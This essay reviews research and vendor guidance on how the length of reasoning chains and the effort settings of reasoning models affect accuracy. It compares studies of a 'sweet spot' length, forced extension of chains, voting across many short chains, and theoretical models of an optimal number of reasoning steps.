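Companies that sell reasoning models now mostly offer named effort levels instead of exact token budgets. OpenAI offers up to seven, from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, lists five, from "low" to "max", and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Google Cloud presents the levels in Gemini 3 and later models as a simpler form of token budget. Anthropic also puts an effort menu in its Claude app, so people who aren't programmers can choose a level too.

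Both OpenAI and Anthropic advise customers against choosing the highest reasoning level by default. OpenAI recommends its second-highest level, "xhigh", only where a customer's own tests show a clear benefit. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests that customers moving to GPT-5.6 from an older model try their current level and the one below it, since the newer model can often do as well with fewer tokens. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises starting at "high", the middle of its five levels, because that level gives most of the gain and higher levels help unevenly. Its guidance on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, warns that "max" can lead to overthinking on some tasks, such as those that require structured output.

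Prompting is an unreliable substitute for these settings. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that, at medium effort or above, Fable 5.2 still reasoned when instructed to answer directly without deliberating. Yet the effort setting is also conveyed as text, which Anthropic's system writes into the prompt. Presumably the model learned in training to respond to that text, much as L1 learned to respond to a number of tokens.

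Customers who need a strict limit can cap the total output. OpenAI warns that a model may reach this cap before it has written any visible answer, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. The cut-off on GSM8K, by contrast, made the model answer from its unfinished reasoning. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, then adjusting the figure once customers know how much their prompts require.

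## What the results mean for test-time scaling

Marjanović and colleagues write that their results "should not be interpreted as evidence against test-time scaling". They say a model that can't solve a problem with a short reasoning chain may eventually solve it with a longer one. The rising part of their curves fits this idea. Their multiplication test is less encouraging, because above 12×12 digits the model almost always failed, however long it reasoned.

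A better reason to accept the disclaimer is that the team never tested test-time scaling as their introduction defines it, which is forcing a model to think longer. They sorted chains by the lengths the model produced on its own. In the GSM8K test they cut long chains short, but they never extended a short one. They therefore go too far when they add that generating chains beyond the best range "will lead to diminished performance", because sorting finished chains can't establish what will happen when someone lengthens a chain.

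### Three meanings of "longer"

Accuracy may respond differently to longer chains depending on what made them longer. The study compared the lengths of chains that the same model wrote for the same problem. Training can also make a model write longer chains in general, as happened with R1-Zero, or someone can prevent a model from ending its chain.

DeepSeek reported that R1-0528, its May 2025 update of R1, reasons for longer on AIME problems than the original and gets more of them right. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) collected 20 of the updated model's reasoning chains per question on three maths competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, they scored the shortest chain, a random one and the longest. The table gives accuracy, with average length in tokens in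 brackets.

| Test | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% (11,229) | 83.8% (16,862) | 70.0% (22,603) |
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% (13,244) | 82.5% (18,557) | 66.7% (23,570) |
| HMMT 2025 | 83.3% (13,777) | 68.2% (21,444) | 40.0% (27,670) |
| Science questions | 75.8% (8,116) | 76.2% (11,843) | 63.1% (17,963) |

The updated R1's typical chain on AIME 2024 was about twice as long as the roughly 8,000 tokens that the original R1 used in the Thoughtology prompt test. Yet its longest chains were much less accurate than randomly chosen ones on every test. A model can therefore improve as its chains grow and still be least accurate on its longest chains. The extra length may not have caused the improvement, since further training can change much else about a model.

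Hassid and colleagues excluded chains that hit the token limit, so cut-off answers do not explain the fall. The evidence that the shortest chain beats a random one is weaker. For this model, the gap is large only on HMMT, a competition with 30 problems, where the shortest chain gets 25 right and a random one gets about 20. On the other three tests, the two score within a percentage point of each other.

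### The case for more computation

OpenAI's results for o1 remain the best-known evidence for test-time scaling. Accuracy rose with thinking time, and rose again when OpenAI combined many reasoning chains. Snell and colleagues had argued in 2024 that extra computation at answer time can help more than using a larger model. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) credit that work with more than fourfold efficiency gains over best-of-N, which generates many answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

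Muennighoff and colleagues applied test-time scaling to small open models in *s1* (2025), from which the Thoughtology team borrowed its cut-off procedure. *s1* also has a procedure for lengthening chains. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. This improved accuracy, which is direct evidence that lengthening a chain can help.

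Live Science reported in September 2026 ("Why would you ruin your career?") that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The proof shows that they can, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and any account of overthinking must allow that extra test-time computation can be useful in cases like this. But OpenAI spread the computation across many agents rather than putting it all into one chain, so the result is compatible with a limit on how long any single chain should run.

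### Making one chain continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, took the "Wait" method much further by adding the word repeatedly. They tested three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its normal chains, which averaged 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other two models, and on MATH-500 and AIME-24.

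Because the researchers imposed the extra length, this experiment can show that length causes harm, which sorting chains by length can't. But the treatment was extreme, with final chains over 40 times their normal length on grade-school problems. "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, so a model that has already answered correctly may look for an error that isn't there. The fall in accuracy shows that forced reasoning can go on too long, but a long chain that the model writes unprompted on a hard problem may be quite different.

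Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_model and standard deviation σ_model, and the reward is another bell curve, centred on μ_reward with width σ_reward. If the centres are far apart, spreading the answers out at first puts more of them near the reward, but eventually scatters them everywhere. From their formula, the average reward is highest when

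$$\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{reward}}^2 = (\mu_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{reward}})^2$$

They found that the entropy of the final answers, a measure of their variety, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 on GSM8K as chains grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. This fits their explanation, but widely scattered answers can't mostly be right, so the rise in entropy partly restates the fall in accuracy. They also call the early gains an "illusion", which seems too strong. At 1,100 tokens the model got five more questions right per hundred, and a user would benefit from that whatever the cause.

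In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning might hurt performance. In one, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with as many as five irrelevant snippets of mathematics. The answer is always 2. In "controlled" tests, they requested more or less reasoning through the prompt or a built-in effort setting. In "natural" tests, they let the model choose how long to reason, collected five responses per question and ranked them by length.

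Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew, both when it chose the length itself and when it was asked for more reasoning. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, but only when it chose the length itself. This would be expected if confusion caused the long chains, rather than long chains causing the confusion. However, requests changed the length of reasoning only modestly, and may not have lengthened R1's enough to do harm. In a version of the test that framed the distractors as famous paradoxes, R1's accuracy did fall when it was asked for more reasoning.

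Another task used logic puzzles whose clues together allow only one solution. OpenAI's o3-mini did better on these at higher effort settings, but when it chose the length itself, its longer responses did worse. Whether longer reasoning helps can therefore depend on what makes it longer, even for the same model on the same task.

These tasks can't show how common the problem is, because Gema and colleagues designed them to expose it. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning. Gema and colleagues conclude that test-time scaling "remains promising" but can reinforce flawed patterns of reasoning.

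### Several chains instead of one

If one long chain works poorly, the same tokens can be split among several short ones. Ghosal and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, using about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question. Extending one chain with repeated "Wait" lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points from its normal level. Generating separate chains and taking the most common answer raised it by 10.1 points. At 385 tokens each, about 40 chains fit within that budget.

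However, voting can only find the most common answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong result more certain. More copies of the usual chain will not solve such a problem, but a longer or better chain might.

Hassid and colleagues combine voting with a preference for short chains. Their method, *short-m@k*, starts *k* chains at once, stops them all when the first *m* have finished, and takes a vote among those *m*. With *m* = 1, it uses the first chain to finish. On one 49-billion-parameter model, this matched ordinary voting with up to 40% fewer reasoning tokens. With *m* = 3, it beat ordinary voting at every level of computation they tested on the maths problems, and took up to 33% less time. Choosing short chains can help whether length causes errors or only accompanies them.

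This preference has limits. As the number of chains grew, ordinary voting overtook the single shortest chain in three of the four models. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions still need longer reasoning, so a chain should be judged short only relative to others for the same question. Running many chains can also waste computation. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) finds that the number of chains that suits a whole system is inefficient for individual questions.

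### Why a best length could exist

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, offer a simple reason for a peak. Splitting a task into more steps makes each step easier, but every additional step is another chance to go wrong. Their model uses a long addition as the task. Apart from a constant factor that does not affect where the peak lies, the accuracy of a chain with *N* steps is

$$A(N) = \left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

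Here *T* is the number of additions, *M* is the model's ability and *C* is the greatest difficulty its training covered. The first bracket is the chance of setting up a step correctly, and the second is the chance of working it out correctly. Only the second improves with more steps. The power *N* is there because every step has to be right.

Take *T* = 10, *M* = 20 and *C* = 1,000:

| Steps | Chance that each step is right | Chance that the answer is right |
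|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 74.3% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 86.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 94.1% | 54.1% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 49.3% |
| 50 | 98.0% | 36.6% |

Accuracy peaks at four steps, although individual steps go on getting more reliable. The top is also quite flat, so anything from two to ten steps does nearly as well. The exact position of the peak is

$$N^* = \frac{TZ}{M(Z+1)}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\!\left(-\frac{1-T/C}{e}\right)$$

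where *W*₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert function, which solves equations of the form *we*ʷ = *x*. In the example, *N** is 3.9. Doubling the number of additions raises it to 5.7, and doubling the model's ability instead halves it to 1.9. The best length therefore grows with difficulty and shrinks with ability.

Wu and colleagues tested both predictions on Qwen2.5 models. They collected 60 solutions of varied length for each of 30 hard competition problems. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. Across 100 questions, the best length was longer on those the small model got right less often. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) supports the link between length and difficulty. In three other small Qwen2.5 models, training settled on longer reasoning for the harder levels of a competition set than for GSM8K.

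The theory also predicts that reinforcement learning will move a model towards its best reasoning length. A small model that Wu and colleagues trained on problems with 24 additions settled on five steps, where its accuracy was highest. If the theory is right, R1-Zero's chains grew because they started out too short. The theory does not explain the excess reasoning on GSM8K as easily. It may occur because a reward for correctness alone does not encourage a model to stop sooner when it gets a problem right at almost any length.

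A larger difficulty is that the formula doesn't account for checking. It assumes that one wrong step ruins the answer and that no later step can repair it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model reflection or backtracking explicitly, and treat them as further ways to divide up a task. But most of a long DeepSeek-R1 chain is rechecking, which doesn't make the remaining steps any smaller. The theory explains well how finely to divide a first attempt, but it is less able to explain why a fifth recheck should do harm.

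*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts a best length that shrinks as models become more capable. It treats reasoning as a tree of small classification problems, each a choice among the same number of options. According to its abstract, reasoning makes results worse if that number is below a threshold, and above the threshold there is a best depth. Two different sets of assumptions therefore lead to a best length, which makes the general idea more plausible, but neither derivation shows that DeepSeek-R1's errors arise in the way it describes.

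### Errors that become more likely along the chain

In the formula of Wu and colleagues, a step late in the chain is no riskier than an early one. Guo, Wu and Yiu propose that it is. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier text when it computes each token. As the text grows, they argue, attention spreads more thinly, and the model finds it harder to recover the current state of the problem. They give the chance of error at step *d* as

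$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

For GPT-4o they use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and *L*eff = 150, so the risk of an error starts near 2% and rises by about 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of an error-free chain drops to one half at about 22 steps, which they call the "deterministic horizon". If the risk had stayed at 2%, the horizon would be about 35 steps. The constant 2% still accounts for most of the accumulated risk at 22 steps.

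In one test in the Thoughtology paper, the team asked DeepSeek-R1 to state a historical fact, solve ten AIME problems and then repeat the fact. When it did state a fact first, it recalled it nearly 85% of the time. Early text evidently remains available after very long reasoning, but not reliably enough for tasks where every step must be exact.

Guo, Wu and Yiu tried to distinguish their explanation from one based on models' length preferences, which they associate with Wu and colleagues. The main task they gave models was to rearrange a list by swapping neighbours. They reasoned that if poor choice of length were the problem, training on solutions of the best length should add at least 5 percentage points, and encouraging longer reasoning should add more than 10. Their own theory predicted gains below 3 and 2 points respectively. The observed gains were 0.9 and 0.8.

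This is a weak test of the two theories. Guo, Wu and Yiu say that the rival predictions are their own extrapolations, and *When More Is Less* does not imply that encouraging longer chains would help. It would predict a loss if the chains were already too long. The training result comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model and 5,000 examples. When the researchers told models the correct number of moves, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on average, enough to pass the threshold they had set for the rival theory. They accept that both mechanisms probably contribute.

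This experiment also differs from a direct test of the sweet spot, because Guo, Wu and Yiu mostly plot accuracy against the smallest number of moves that solves a puzzle. Puzzles that need more moves are harder, so the fall in accuracy does not show that a longer reasoning chain on the same puzzle would do worse.

They also found that on puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, DeepSeek-R1 scored 39.7% by reasoning alone and 93.1% with access to a program that solves such puzzles exactly. A perfect solver is the most favourable case for using a tool, but the same plausibly holds for tasks like multiplying nine-digit numbers, where a calculator is a better use of computation than another thousand tokens of checking.

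### How later papers cite the finding

Later papers tend to make stronger claims about the sweet spot than the study's design supports. For example, Ghosal and colleagues credit Marjanović and colleagues with finding that "increasing the number of thinking tokens" generally lowers average accuracy on AIME. But Marjanović and colleagues did not increase the number of tokens in that experiment, and the description omits the part of the curve where accuracy rises.

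*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a January 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, reports that research "consistently" finds that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. It cites Thoughtology, Ghosal and colleagues, and Gema and colleagues, but doesn't distinguish lengths that the model chose from lengths that researchers imposed. "Consistently" is also hard to reconcile with the results of Gema and colleagues, who found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests and different trends in different models.

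Some of this comes from the original paper, whose abstract says that extra inference time "can impair model performance". Guo, Wu and Yiu are more careful, citing the study only for DeepSeek-R1's tendency to ruminate, which is visible in its reasoning chains.
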